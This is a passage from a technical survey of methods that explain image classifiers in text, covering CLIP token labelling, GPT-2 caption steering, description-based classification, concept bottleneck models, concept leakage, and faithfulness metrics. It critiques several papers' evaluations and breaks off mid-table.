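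Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, label smaller units, the tokens inside a vision transformer. A token is a vector, and each layer has one for every patch of the picture, plus one for the whole. Tokens at intermediate layers are not in CLIP's shared space, so they can't be compared directly with text vectors. The researchers therefore pass a single token through the remaining layers with attention switched off, so that it receives nothing from other patches. They assume that the token keeps its meaning. The last layer's output is in the shared space, and they retrieve the text nearest to it.

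They then used the labels to edit CLIP while it was running. In one experiment, they pasted the word "ocean" onto 100 satellite pictures of forests and had CLIP choose among five labels. CLIP recognised only 1% as forest. When they set to zero every token whose nearest text was about words or writing, it recognised 98%. Zeroing the same number of random tokens raised this to only 17%. The tokens labelled as writing evidently caused the writing's effect on the prediction in these pictures, which similarity scores could not have shown.

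In another experiment, they took pictures that CLIP had labelled "highway" and replaced the tokens labelled as cars with plane tokens from airport pictures. CLIP then labelled 73% of them "airport", compared with 18% after random replacements. This result is harder to interpret because, by the later layers, a plane token has already exchanged information with its neighbours and may contain information about the runway.

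Deleting labelled tokens tests a proposed reason for a prediction directly on the network, and the procedure would also work for other predictions. For example, one could delete the tokens labelled "cushion" from a cat picture and see whether the predicted class changes. But the token labels rely on CLIP's text encoder, so for an ordinary transformer classifier one would first have to map the last layer into a space shared with text.

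### Writing a sentence towards the feature vector

Sammani and Deligiannis extend their method from phrases to full sentences, using their map from text to classifier weights to score each sentence against the feature vector z. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, generates the sentences. Its weights stay fixed, and the method steers it by adjusting a prefix of five vectors in each attention block, which influence every word it generates.

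1. GPT-2 receives a short opening such as "Photo shows" and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The method keeps the 512 most likely tokens.
2. It adds each token to the sentence so far, sends the 512 results through the sentence encoder and the text-to-weights map, and computes each one's cosine with z.
3. A softmax turns these cosines into target probabilities q_k. The method adjusts the prefix to bring GPT-2's probabilities p_k closer to them, by reducing −Σ_k q_k log p_k. A second term in the loss keeps GPT-2 close to what it would have written without the prefix, so that the text stays fluent.
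4. GPT-2 runs again with the new prefix, and its most likely token joins the sentence.
5. The method repeats steps 1 to 4 until the sentence ends or reaches 20 tokens.

It then writes another sentence with the prefix it has learned, and repeats this until it has 20 sentences. The final explanation is the sentence with the highest CLIP-Score, which is CLIP's measure of how well a text matches a picture. The process can score about 200,000 partial sentences (20 × 20 × 512), which is part of the reason one explanation takes about 35 seconds on a graphics card.

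Using CLIP-Score to choose among the 20 sentences brings back CLIP, the model that the text-to-weights map was designed to avoid. Sammani and Deligiannis sensibly wanted to select the sentence with a measure other than the cosine similarity that had guided the writing. But CLIP has no access to the classifier. If one sentence named a subtle cue that the classifier used and another described the picture more completely, CLIP-Score would tend to favour the description.

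The earlier steps also produce a description. The cosine compares the sentence with everything in z, as in Text-To-Concept, and does not use the predicted class separately. Sammani and Deligiannis call the task "faithful image captioning" and use the same procedure to caption everyday photographs. Their nine sentence openings are all caption phrases, such as "Image of" and "Picture showing", and none contains "because". The "because" in the published explanations therefore seems to come from how the researchers present the captions, not from any score.

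For the turtle labelled a volcano, the published sentence describes "fire burning on the volcano lava flows, a bright red glow erupts". The method allows the class name in its explanations, unlike the candidate pools for TEXTER and FaithTrace, so the sentence uses the word "volcano" to justify the label "volcano". Only the red glow is likely to describe this picture, but the method scores the sentence as a whole, so the reader has to pick that part out.

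Several other sentences contain mistakes. Sammani and Deligiannis divide their main examples into those with and without "contextual errors", and argue that even the sentences with errors help users understand the classifier. One sentence describes a tree frog with its head "covered by a green lizard on top". They take this to mean that the classifier recognised the frog by its green, lizard-like head. That may be true, but they needed the picture to correct the sentence. Someone who already knows what a tree frog looks like could find a sensible reading for many wrong sentences.

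The researchers are more cautious about the examples they list as failures. The sentence for a crossword puzzle mentions answers to test questions on computer basics. They think the text printed above the puzzle resembled a list of answers, and they call the mention of a computer a hallucination. The method produced obscenities for a crane because a word for a male bird also has a vulgar meaning, and the sentence encoder places the two meanings close together.

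The jellyfish example is more promising. The sentence mentions a glow, and Sammani and Deligiannis found that most of the jellyfish in the ImageNet training pictures were glowing. They conclude that ResNet-50 learned a shortcut. The training data make that plausible, but the sentence could also merely describe a glowing jellyfish, whether or not ResNet-50 relied on the glow.

### One word for each class

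Moayeri and colleagues had earlier used a simpler method to decode text from the classification head. They took the weight vector of each ImageNet class, rescaled it to resemble the feature vectors of images, and mapped it to CLIP's space with their affine aligner. They then used ZeroCap, an existing method that steers GPT-2 towards a CLIP vector, to complete the phrase "Image of a". They limited the completion to one word to reduce GPT-2's hallucinations.

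Because the method starts from the weights, its words describe what the head responds to rather than everything in one picture. For ResNet-50, it produced "clock" for "Hourglass" and "jug" for "Water Jug", but "glucose" for "Ballpoint Pen".

To check the words, online workers looked at a collage of pictures from each class and said how the word related to them. The percentages are cumulative:

| Classifier | Names something related to the pictures | Names the main object or a similar one | Names the main object |
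|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | 94.48 | 84.60 | 69.51 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.14 | 88.37 | 71.36 |
| DINO vision transformer | 92.18 | 76.45 | 60.47 |

Moayeri and colleagues report that the method works in over 92% of cases, where a case counts if workers considered the word at all related to the pictures. Between 60% and 71% of the words named the main object.

Even the higher figures are unreliable. Two workers judged each word as related or unrelated, and on average they agreed 88.9% of the time. If 94% of all answers are "related", two workers who answer independently at that rate will agree about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²), so the workers hardly agreed on which words were unrelated. The researchers call the agreement high, but they put the chance level at 25%.

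In about 11% of the judgements, the word named something common in the pictures other than the main object. For example, the DINO transformer's word for "Water Tower" was "freeway". Moayeri and colleagues suggest using such words to find features that a classifier wrongly relies on. The words are a reasonable starting point, since they come from the classifier's own weights. But the aligner can introduce things that often appear together in its training pictures, and GPT-2 can introduce words that often appear together in text.

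### Words that no score supports

Weighted sums and sentences treat extra words differently. SpLiCE gives a weight of zero to any word that matches too little of the remainder, and the size of the final remainder shows how much the words fail to cover. A sentence has no such remainder. Sammani and Deligiannis require at least ten tokens, so GPT-2 has to continue even if the first two words already cover everything useful. At each step, GPT-2 adds its most likely token, whether or not that token raises the cosine with z.

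This can add fluent details that the features don't support. The sentence for an apiary, a place where people keep bees, ends with "for Honeybee Foods", which sounds like a company name. The one for an airliner mentions "a high speed", which a still photograph can hardly show. A reader can't tell these additions from the supported parts, because both follow the word "because" in the same grammatical sentence.

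A simple check would be to delete each phrase in turn from the finished sentence and score the rest against z again. If the cosine doesn't fall, the features don't support the phrase, and the method could drop it. A sentence with five phrases needs only five more scores, compared with the 200,000 the method may already have computed.

The check would not justify the word "because", since z also contains features that don't matter to the prediction. To justify it, the sentence would have to match a different vector. TextCAM's sum of channel meanings is one candidate, because it weights each channel by its contribution to the class logit and is already in CLIP's space, so ZeroCap can decode it.

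## Classifiers that decide from the statement scores

A justification written after a decision needs separate evidence that it is related to that decision. One way to avoid this problem is to have the classifier choose the class using the statements' matching scores. If it chooses a class because that class's statements scored highest, those statements seem to be the reason by definition.

### Classification by description

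Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, built such a classifier from CLIP without any training. GPT-3 lists visual features of each class, such as a beak and feathers for "hen", and Menon and Vondrick call these statements descriptors. The score of class c for picture x is the average match of its descriptors:

s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) Σ_{d in D(c)} φ(d, x)

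D(c) is the list of descriptors for class c, |D(c)| is their number, and φ(d, x) is CLIP's score for how well descriptor d matches image x. The classifier picks the class with the highest average score. A user can find out why it answered "hen" by checking which hen descriptors scored highest.

This classifier was more accurate than matching pictures to class names alone, although interpretable classifiers usually lose some accuracy. With one of the smaller CLIP models, it classified 62.97% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 58.46% for class names alone. Across four CLIP models, the gain was 3 to 5 percentage points on ImageNet, 4 to 7 on satellite photographs and 0.4 to 1.8 on bird species. Menon and Vondrick call the classifier "explainable by construction", and write that we can know it labelled a picture a tiger because of the stripes and not the tail.

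CLIP scores each descriptor together with the class name, as in "hen which has a beak". Menon and Vondrick include the class name because many descriptors are relative. A mouse's "long tail", for example, is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". The drawback is that "hen which has a beak" can score well simply because the picture shows a hen.

### A hen and a duck

Suppose each class has three descriptors, and CLIP gives these scores to a picture of a hen:

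| Text | Hen | Duck |
|---|---|---|
| First descriptor | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Second descriptor | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Third descriptor | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Class name alone | 0.265 | 0.255 |

"Hen" scores 0.01 higher than the other class. It is also ahead by 0.01 when only the bare class names are scored, so we could delete all six descriptors without changing the prediction or the margin. But if the first descriptor for "hen" is the beak, a user will see 0.29 at the top of the list and wrongly conclude that the beak determined the prediction.

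Subtracting the name's score from each descriptor's score gives the amount that descriptor adds. The hen descriptors add 0.025, −0.005 and −0.005, an average of 0.005. The duck descriptors add 0.015, −0.005 and 0.005, which also average 0.005. Because the averages are equal, the descriptors had no effect on the decision, even though the sum that produced it is exact and every term in it has a readable label.

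This subtraction would be an easy check on real pictures, since it needs only one more text vector per class. It would also find the cases where descriptors matter. Menon and Vondrick give an example with the game Wordle and the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, both of which became famous after CLIP was trained. They added a few pictures of each to ImageNet's and searched for them. Searching with the descriptors retrieved all of the new pictures within the top ten results, while searching with the names alone retrieved none of the Wordle pictures and 10% of those of the ship. CLIP had learned little about the names, so the successful searches must have depended mostly on the descriptors.

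### Replacing the descriptors with random words

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, asked whether the accuracy gain comes from what the descriptors mean. They kept the class name and replaced the description with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m". Every class got the same 30 random texts. These are the average accuracies over eight datasets with the smaller CLIP model:

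| Text added to the class name | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34 |
| GPT-3 descriptors | 58.56 |
| A random set of GPT-3 descriptors, the same for every class | 58.16 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |
| GPT-3 descriptors of another class | 55.03 |

Nonsense text did as well as the descriptors, although the descriptors were ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points with two other CLIP models. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from averaging over many versions of a prompt, which gives a more robust vector for the class. When they used each class's best-matching descriptor instead of the average, accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the 55.01% for class names alone.

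The gain was also smaller than it first appeared. Roth and colleagues compared the descriptors with CLIP's standard prompt, "A photo of a ...", which classifies 62.01% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Descriptors improve on that baseline by 1.1 points instead of 4.5.

The content of descriptors can change CLIP's decisions. In the last row of the table, descriptors of the wrong class lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. GPT-3's descriptors also changed more individual predictions than random words did, and adding them to random words and a broad category hint (such as "food") raised average accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%.

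But the effect of wrong descriptors varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 43.29% to 33.63% on satellite photographs but barely changed on bird species, going from 52.47% to 52.52%. One species' descriptors therefore worked as well for another, even though users would particularly want to know which feature identified the bird.

The random words also show why additive explanations need caution. The class score is still an exact average, so "foot loud" has a precise share in the decision "hen", just as "a beak" did.

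### Bottlenecks filled by CLIP scores

Classification by description fixes in advance which statements count for which class. A concept bottleneck model learns this from labelled pictures. It first predicts a score for each named concept and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Early versions needed people to mark the concepts in every training picture. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used CLIP's scores instead:

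1. GPT-3 lists concepts for each class. A program removes those that are too close to a class name or to each other, and those that CLIP hardly finds in the training pictures.
2. CLIP scores every training picture against every concept.
3. A linear map W_c turns the existing classifier's feature vector z into one number per concept. Training adjusts W_c so that each number rises and falls across the pictures with CLIP's score for that concept. To measure the agreement, Oikarinen and colleagues standardise both lists of values, cube them and take the cosine. Cubing gives more weight to pictures that match a concept strongly. They drop concepts whose agreement stays below 0.45.
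4. A new classification head W_F predicts the class from these numbers. A penalty sets most of its weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 concepts per class.

The cost in accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points:

| Dataset | Original classifier | Original features, sparse head | Label-Free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 |
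| CUB (birds) | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 |

Because W_F is new, the result is a new classifier, which can make different mistakes from the original even if its accuracy is similar. Someone who wants to know why the original mistook a turtle for a volcano may find that the bottleneck model gets the turtle right, or gets it wrong for another reason.

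*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduces LaBo, which leaves out W_c and passes CLIP's own scores to the head. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class, another language model splits them into shorter statements, and a selection procedure favours statements that match few classes and together cover many features. Before training, each class's weights in the head are set higher for the statements GPT-3 wrote for that class.

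Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. Over 11 datasets, LaBo averaged 63.35% accuracy against 51.69% with one training picture per class. It was less accurate than the linear classifier with 16 pictures per class (79.11% against 81.53%) and with all the training data (85.72% against 87.38%). GPT-3's knowledge of which features belong to which class probably helps most when there are few training pictures.

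Both of these heads add up weighted scores. CLIP-QDA instead models the scores of each class as a Gaussian distribution with its own average and spread, and picks the class under which the picture's scores are most probable. This suits CLIP because its scores have no fixed zero, and the model compares each score with what is usual for the class. For example, a low score for "crest" can count in favour of a bird without one.

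### Asking questions in turn, or writing the reason first

A head with 30 concepts per class still gives the user a long list to read. Variational Information Pursuit shortens it by selecting questions about the picture one at a time. A network picks the question whose answer is expected to be most informative about the class, given the answers so far, and a classifier updates its prediction after each answer. The process stops once the classifier is confident enough. The explanation is the list of questions and answers, which is all the information about the picture that the classifier uses.

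If the answers are yes or no, this also limits how much information they can carry. Seven answers distinguish at most 128 cases, so a classifier for 200 bird species needs at least eight questions to identify every species. Numerical scores don't have this limit, since a single score could in principle encode the species in its decimals.

Explanation Bottleneck Models need no list of concepts. A pretrained captioning model writes a text about the picture, and a classifier predicts the class from that text. During training, the classification error also changes the captioning model, which might start to use certain words as a code for certain classes. To prevent this, a second term in the loss keeps the model's output close to that of the original captioning model. The classifier receives only the text, but we still don't know what in the picture caused the model to write a phrase such as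 "red glow".

### Scores that carry more than their names

A score called "curved beak" may run slightly higher for every picture of one species, whatever the beak looks like. A head trained on species labels will use that difference. The score then carries information about the label beyond the concept it names, which researchers call leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines concept-task leakage as how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does.

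Graded scores make leakage easy. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that 90% of CLIP's concept scores on CIFAR-10 lie between 0.11 and 0.19. Few of these scores are a clear yes or no, and the head can use every small difference between them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) isolates the effect using artificial data in which the concepts carry no information about the label. A bottleneck with graded scores still reached high accuracy, while one restricted to yes-or-no values fell to about 0.5, as expected with uninformative concepts.

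A second cause is simple algebra. If W_c and W_F are both linear, the class logits are

W_F (W_c z) = (W_F W_c) z

so the whole model is one linear classifier on z. If there are at least as many concepts as features, and W_c loses no information, a suitable W_F can reproduce any linear classifier whatever the concepts are called.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a version of this for a W_c filled with random numbers. With k concepts and d features, the average squared error in reproducing a logit w · z + b is at most

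λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

for k below d, and zero from k = d upwards. Here λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The ImageNet model by Oikarinen and colleagues had 4,505 concepts for 2,048 features, so a random layer of the same size could have matched the original classifier exactly. The proof assumes that the head may use all the concepts, which theirs could not.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear bottleneck models were over 85% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes even when their "concepts" were terms from Roman law or random strings.

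A sparse head makes random concepts less useful, but they can still outperform the Label-Free model. When Srivastava and colleagues allowed an average of five concepts per class, random concepts reached 41.49% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 60.30% for the Label-Free model. On birds, however, random concepts reached 68.91% and the Label-Free model 53.51%. The encoder in the bird experiment had been trained on the same 200 species, so its features probably separate them well along almost any direction.

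Human labels don't prevent leakage either. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers directly on the features that annotators had marked in each bird photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while bottleneck models that supposedly use only these features commonly exceed 70%. The true limit could be somewhat higher than 37.5%, because a single annotator labelled each picture and yes-or-no labels leave out differences of degree.

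Saralajew and colleagues then investigated where the extra accuracy came from by limiting the encoder so that each feature depended on only a small patch of the picture. The accuracy of a separate classifier using the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the additional information had come from elsewhere in the picture, such as other parts of the bird or the background.

Saralajew and colleagues cite and share the view that some leakage may be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. This is reasonable if the aim is an accurate classifier that people can correct. Leakage is less helpful for explanation, because a reason missing from the list then affects the decision under the name of another concept.

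### Remedies from 2024 to 2026

Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing bottleneck models only at the same number of concepts per class, preferably about five, so that a person can inspect them all. Their model, VLG-CBM, replaces CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around whatever a phrase names. VLG-CBM discards concepts that never get a box, such as "loud music". With five concepts per class, it reached 73.15% accuracy on ImageNet and 75.79% on birds, close to the accuracy of the original classifiers.

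That success depended partly on another leak. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out that VLG-CBM searches for a concept only in pictures of the classes for which GPT-3 listed it. If GPT-3 lists "red eye" only for grebes, only grebes can get that label, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, VLG-CBM still came close to the original classifier's accuracy on birds, using only one or two concepts per prediction. When they searched for every concept in every picture, accuracy with real concepts fell to 69.12% at about five concepts per prediction.

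Their alternative, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the classifier. A sparse autoencoder splits the features into units, as in TEXTER. GPT-4.1 then compares ten pictures that activate a unit with ten that don't, names the difference, and marks the named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 pictures. A new layer learns from these labels. De Santis and colleagues don't use the autoencoder's units directly, because a unit's name is only a hypothesis about what it does.

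Srivastava and colleagues count the non-zero weights of each class, whereas De Santis and colleagues count the concepts needed to make up 95% of the total absolute contributions for each image. The second measure allows a class to use many concepts as long as each image needs only a few. With an average of five concepts per image, M-CBM reached 73.70% accuracy on birds and 72.18% on ImageNet, compared with 76.67% and 76.15% for the original classifiers. This is probably the best published compromise between accuracy and number of concepts for an existing classifier, but De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that models with random words still do much better than chance.

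Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step between the features and the concept scores, so that the model no longer reduces to a single matrix, and report that the choice of concepts then affects accuracy. But they train the new layer to predict CLIP's scores, each of which is a linear function of CLIP's image vector. If there are more concepts than that vector has dimensions, a linear head could still in principle recover the vector from accurately predicted scores, even if the concepts were random strings.

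f-CBM, from *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), penalises leakage directly with a term in the training loss. It also uses a more flexible head, which is meant to help the model detect the concepts. But low leakage doesn't always mean that a model decides from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* compares four kinds of model, and ECBM has the least leakage, at 0.0017 against 0.05 to 0.11 for the others, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

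Exact measures of leakage also need the true concept labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one classifier on predicted concepts and another on true ones, starting with the concepts least related to the class label, and treating any advantage of the predicted concepts as leakage. People usually fill a bottleneck with CLIP scores because they lack true concept labels. They can still repeat the training with random words in place of the concepts, which gives a baseline that the real concepts should clearly beat.

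### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

In a bottleneck model with a linear head, the logit of class y is

Σ_k w_yk c_k + b_y

where c_k is the score of concept k, w_yk is its weight for the class and b_y is a constant. Setting c_k to zero changes the logit by exactly w_yk c_k. TEXTER and FaithTrace can't offer this, because they connect their phrases to the decision through an approximate map. De Santis and colleagues show how useful it can be with a skin lesion that M-CBM misclassified as a basal cell carcinoma. The main reason it gave was "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which were not there. When they set that score to zero, the model switched to the correct diagnosis.

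This guarantee covers only the numbers. An ordinary linear head gives an equally exact sum. A bottleneck also names each term, and it takes evidence to show that the names are accurate.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether concept scores match their names, using computer-generated shapes whose true colour, shape and texture are known. A Label-Free model trained with CLIP's scores classified 99% of the pictures correctly, but its concept scores were right only 56% of the time. When the researchers replaced its head with the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts, accuracy fell to 54%, because the trained head had learned to use whatever the scores actually measured. With Grounding DINO's labels, the same replacement reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 4%, where guessing gives about 3%. This case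 is extreme because Grounding DINO learned from natural pictures and these were plain shapes on white.

The errors did this damage because they were consistent. When Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped 25% of the true labels at random instead, the errors averaged out and the concept scores were 98% accurate. But if a VLM reports a boat whenever an image contains water, the model learns a "boat" score that tracks water.

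The bird models have similar problems. Saralajew and colleagues hid parts of the birds in the pictures and found that the concept scores of concept embedding models, a common type, hardly changed when the relevant part was covered. Even models limited to small patches often used the head to predict concepts about the wings and tail. If a user looks at the wing and corrects the "brown wing" score, such a model will use the correction as evidence about something else.

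The guarantee also applies only to the complete sum. Srivastava and colleagues tested several bird classifiers by keeping only the five largest weights for each class. The prediction changed for 49% of the pictures with the Label-Free model and 81% with LaBo. It changed for only 0.12% with VLG-CBM, which had been trained to use about five concepts per class and so had few weights to remove. For the other two models, a list of the top five reasons would often have described a different decision from the one the classifier made.

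## Tests of whether the text reflects the classifier's reasoning

A bottleneck model allows a direct test of a stated reason: set the concept's score to zero and see whether the prediction changes. Zero-shot methods don't allow this, because the classifier they explain never used their scores. Researchers have had to choose an indirect measure of faithfulness, and most have chosen one close to the quantity that already selects the text:

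| Method | Selects text by | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| Sammani and Deligiannis | Cosine with z during writing, then CLIP-Score against the photograph | CLIP-Score against the photograph; two comparisons with an image generated from the sentence |
| TEXTER | Similarity to the concept image, through the aligner | Similarity to the same concept image; insertion and deletion of image regions |
| FaithTrace | Directional score | Directional score; influence curves along the same direction |

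A method that optimizes a metric will score well on that metric. A high score shows that the optimization worked, but not that the metric measures faithfulness.

### CLIP-Score and the classifier's own features

Sammani and Deligiannis compared their sentences with those of four generators trained on human-written reasons. These were two versions each of NLX-GPT and of Uni-NLX, a successor that handles several tasks. The test used 1,000 examples from ImageNet-X, a dataset that describes ImageNet categories by their distinctive features. The generators had trained on 141,000 examples from the same dataset. Counting shared words would have favoured them, so Sammani and Deligiannis used three other measures:

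- CLIP-Score measures how well the sentence matches the photograph.
- LPIPS measures how different two images look, and its designers trained it on human judgements. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, first turns the sentence into an image, and LPIPS compares that image with the photograph.
- The feature cosine compares the same two images inside the classifier. It is the cosine between their feature vectors.

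The zero-shot sentences clearly won on CLIP-Score but not on the feature cosine:

| Classifier | CLIP-Score, trained generators | CLIP-Score, zero-shot | Feature cosine, trained generators | Feature cosine, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.38–28.53 | 30.56 | 0.703–0.710 | 0.708 |
| ViT-B/16 | 28.38–28.53 | 30.92 | 0.440–0.450 | 0.425 |
| BEiT-L/16 | 28.38–28.53 | 30.04 | 0.427–0.440 | 0.372 |
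| DINOv2-B | 28.38–28.53 | 30.15 | 0.354–0.362 | 0.314 |

The zero-shot sentences' lead of about 2 points on CLIP-Score is hard to interpret, because the method generates 20 sentences and keeps the one with the highest CLIP-Score. If the 20 scores follow a normal distribution, the highest is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above their mean. A standard deviation of 1 point would therefore be enough for this selection alone to explain nearly all of the lead. The paper reports neither the standard deviation nor the score of an unselected sentence.

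The feature cosine is the only one of the three measures that involves the classifier. Sammani and Deligiannis introduce it, arguing that an image generated from a faithful sentence will activate the same features as the original image. They report it for nine classifiers. The zero-shot sentences rank second for ResNet-50 and last, or tied for last, for the other eight.

In reply, they call the cosine "suboptimal for capturing semantically relevant alignment" because it compares only the direction of two vectors. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0) have a cosine of 1 although the second is twice as long. The example is correct, but it doesn't explain the result. Doubling z doubles every class logit of a linear head, apart from the constant terms, so it rarely changes the predicted class. Ignoring length also doesn't explain why the zero-shot sentences in particular would score low. Sammani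 and Deligiannis also use the same cosine to train their text-to-weights map and to steer GPT-2.

A better objection is that the feature cosine barely tests faithfulness. Each trained generator has the same CLIP-Score for all nine classifiers. CLIP-Score depends only on the photograph and the sentence, so the researchers almost certainly reused the same sentences for every classifier. Those sentences can't reflect anything specific to ResNet-50 or DINOv2-B. Yet for each classifier, their feature cosine is about as high as, or higher than, that of the zero-shot sentences, which are written from that classifier's features. Either the zero-shot sentences are no more faithful than sentences written without the classifier, or the measure can't detect the difference.

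The measure may be unreliable because Stable Diffusion fills in whatever the sentence leaves out, such as the lighting, the pose and the background, and the cosine then compares all the features, including those that hardly affect the prediction. If a classifier relies on a grebe's red eye, a sentence that mentions only the eye might produce a worse match than a full description of the lake. Comparing each feature's contribution to the class logit, w_cj z_j, instead of the raw features would partly solve this problem.

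NLX-GPT's score on one version of LPIPS ranges from 0.717 to 0.723 across the nine classifiers. LPIPS doesn't use the classifier, so this variation probably comes from generating new images for the same sentences. For ResNet-50, the zero-shot sentences score 0.706 and the trained generators score 0.716 to 0.721, where lower is better. That difference is larger than the apparent noise, but it reflects how well the sentences describe the photograph, not how well they reflect the classifier's reasoning.

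Sammani and Deligiannis also tested their phrase lists by adding the 15 best-matching phrases to the prompt with the class name, averaging the resulting text vectors and predicting the class weights from the average. ResNet-50's accuracy with the predicted weights rose from 63.42% to 73.66%, and all 38 classifiers improved. They conclude that the phrases are faithful to the classifier's features.

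This conclusion needs a control with fifteen random phrases, which might help as much as the selected ones. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, random words helped CLIP about as much as real descriptors. The test is also partly circular, because the same map selects the phrases and then turns them into class weights. If that map wrongly places "10 legs" near the weight vector for a tench, adding "10 legs" to the prompt could improve the classification of tenches.

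### Concept images as the standard

Yamauchi and colleagues object to grading explanations against the photograph, because this measures how well the text describes the picture. For TEXTER's main evaluation, they replaced the photograph with TEXTER's own concept image. These are the results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with higher scores being better:

| Compared with | Measure | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
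|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept image | CLIP-Score | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| Concept image | Feature cosine | 0.681 | 0.686 | 0.696 |
| Photograph | CLIP-Score | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Photograph | Feature cosine | 0.764 | 0.773 | 0.768 |

TEXTER has the highest CLIP-Score when the phrases are compared with the concept image, and Text-To-Concept has the highest when they are compared with the photograph. The other four classifiers show the same pattern. In both cases, the highest-scoring method selected its phrases by comparing them with the same image used for scoring. With the concept image, CLIP-Score largely repeats TEXTER's selection step, but uses CLIP's actual vector for the whole image instead of the aligner's predictions for its patches.

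The objection to using the photograph as the standard is sound, but the concept image is better only if it shows what drove the prediction. The classifier usually gives both images the same label, which is only weak evidence that the concept image meets this condition. If the concept image contained something irrelevant to the prediction, a phrase that named it would get a better grade.

The differences are also small. Both CLIP-Score and the generated images use a text that includes the class name, such as "a brambling showing orange plumage". Random phrases reach a feature cosine of 0.764 with the photograph, and the best method adds only 0.009. The class name alone might score nearly as well, but the paper doesn't report that baseline.

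TEXTER's lead was larger on 100 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset whose pictures often show several objects. With ResNet-50, the cosine similarity to the concept image's features was 0.638 for TEXTER, 0.603 for Text-To-Concept and 0.587 for random phrases. The pool for such a picture can cover several objects, which favours a method that takes the predicted class into account.

Yamauchi and colleagues admit that their similarity measures don't directly test whether the text names a cause of the decision. They also say researchers still lack reliable, widely accepted tests of whether textual explanations are faithful.

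### Grading by the directional score

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* grades explanations by the directional score, the same score that FaithTrace uses to rank phrases. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures, these are the percentages in which the top phrase had a negative score, meaning that moving towards it lowered the logit:

| Classifier | Random phrase | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
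|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0 | 43.8 | 30.9 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 39.0 | 25.4 | 3.6 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 35.4 | 29.9 | 2.3 |
| ViT | 62.1 | 42.1 | 27.4 | 0.7 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7 | 48.7 | 62.5 | 4.2 |

FaithTrace is guaranteed to score at least as high as the other three methods on this measure, because all four choose from the same pool of phrases and FaithTrace returns the one with the highest directional score. Even a method that described the classifier's reasoning perfectly could at best tie with it.

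The columns for Text-To-Concept and TEXTER are more informative because neither method uses the directional score. TEXTER does better than Text-To-Concept for four classifiers, which gives some support for isolating the important neurons first. It does clearly worse for DINO ViT-S/8, but it is the best method for that classifier on the similarity measures of Yamauchi and colleagues. At least one of these measures must therefore be a poor guide to faithfulness, and the scores alone don't show which.

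### Influence curves

The directional score describes an infinitely small step. The FaithTrace paper supplements it with influence curves, which measure what happens when z moves a noticeable distance towards a phrase or away from it. They use the classifier's confidence in class c instead of the raw logit:

p_c(z) = σ(g_c(z) − max_{j≠c} g_j(z))

The difference in brackets is the margin by which class c leads its strongest competitor. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns this margin into a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 when the two classes are tied. If v is the phrase's direction, scaled to length 1, a step of size α gives two values:

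insertion = p_c(z + αv) − p_c(z)

deletion = p_c(z) − p_c(z − αv)

Insertion is how much the classifier's confidence rises when z moves towards the phrase, and deletion is how much it falls when z moves away from it. Each is summed over six step sizes, from 1% to 32% of the length of z. A phrase with higher sums counts as more faithful.

Using margins adds information about the other classes. With raw logits and a linear head, insertion and deletion would both equal α times the directional score, so the curves would add no information beyond that score.

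These are the sums for the three top phrases, averaged over the same 1,000 pictures:

| Classifier and measure | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
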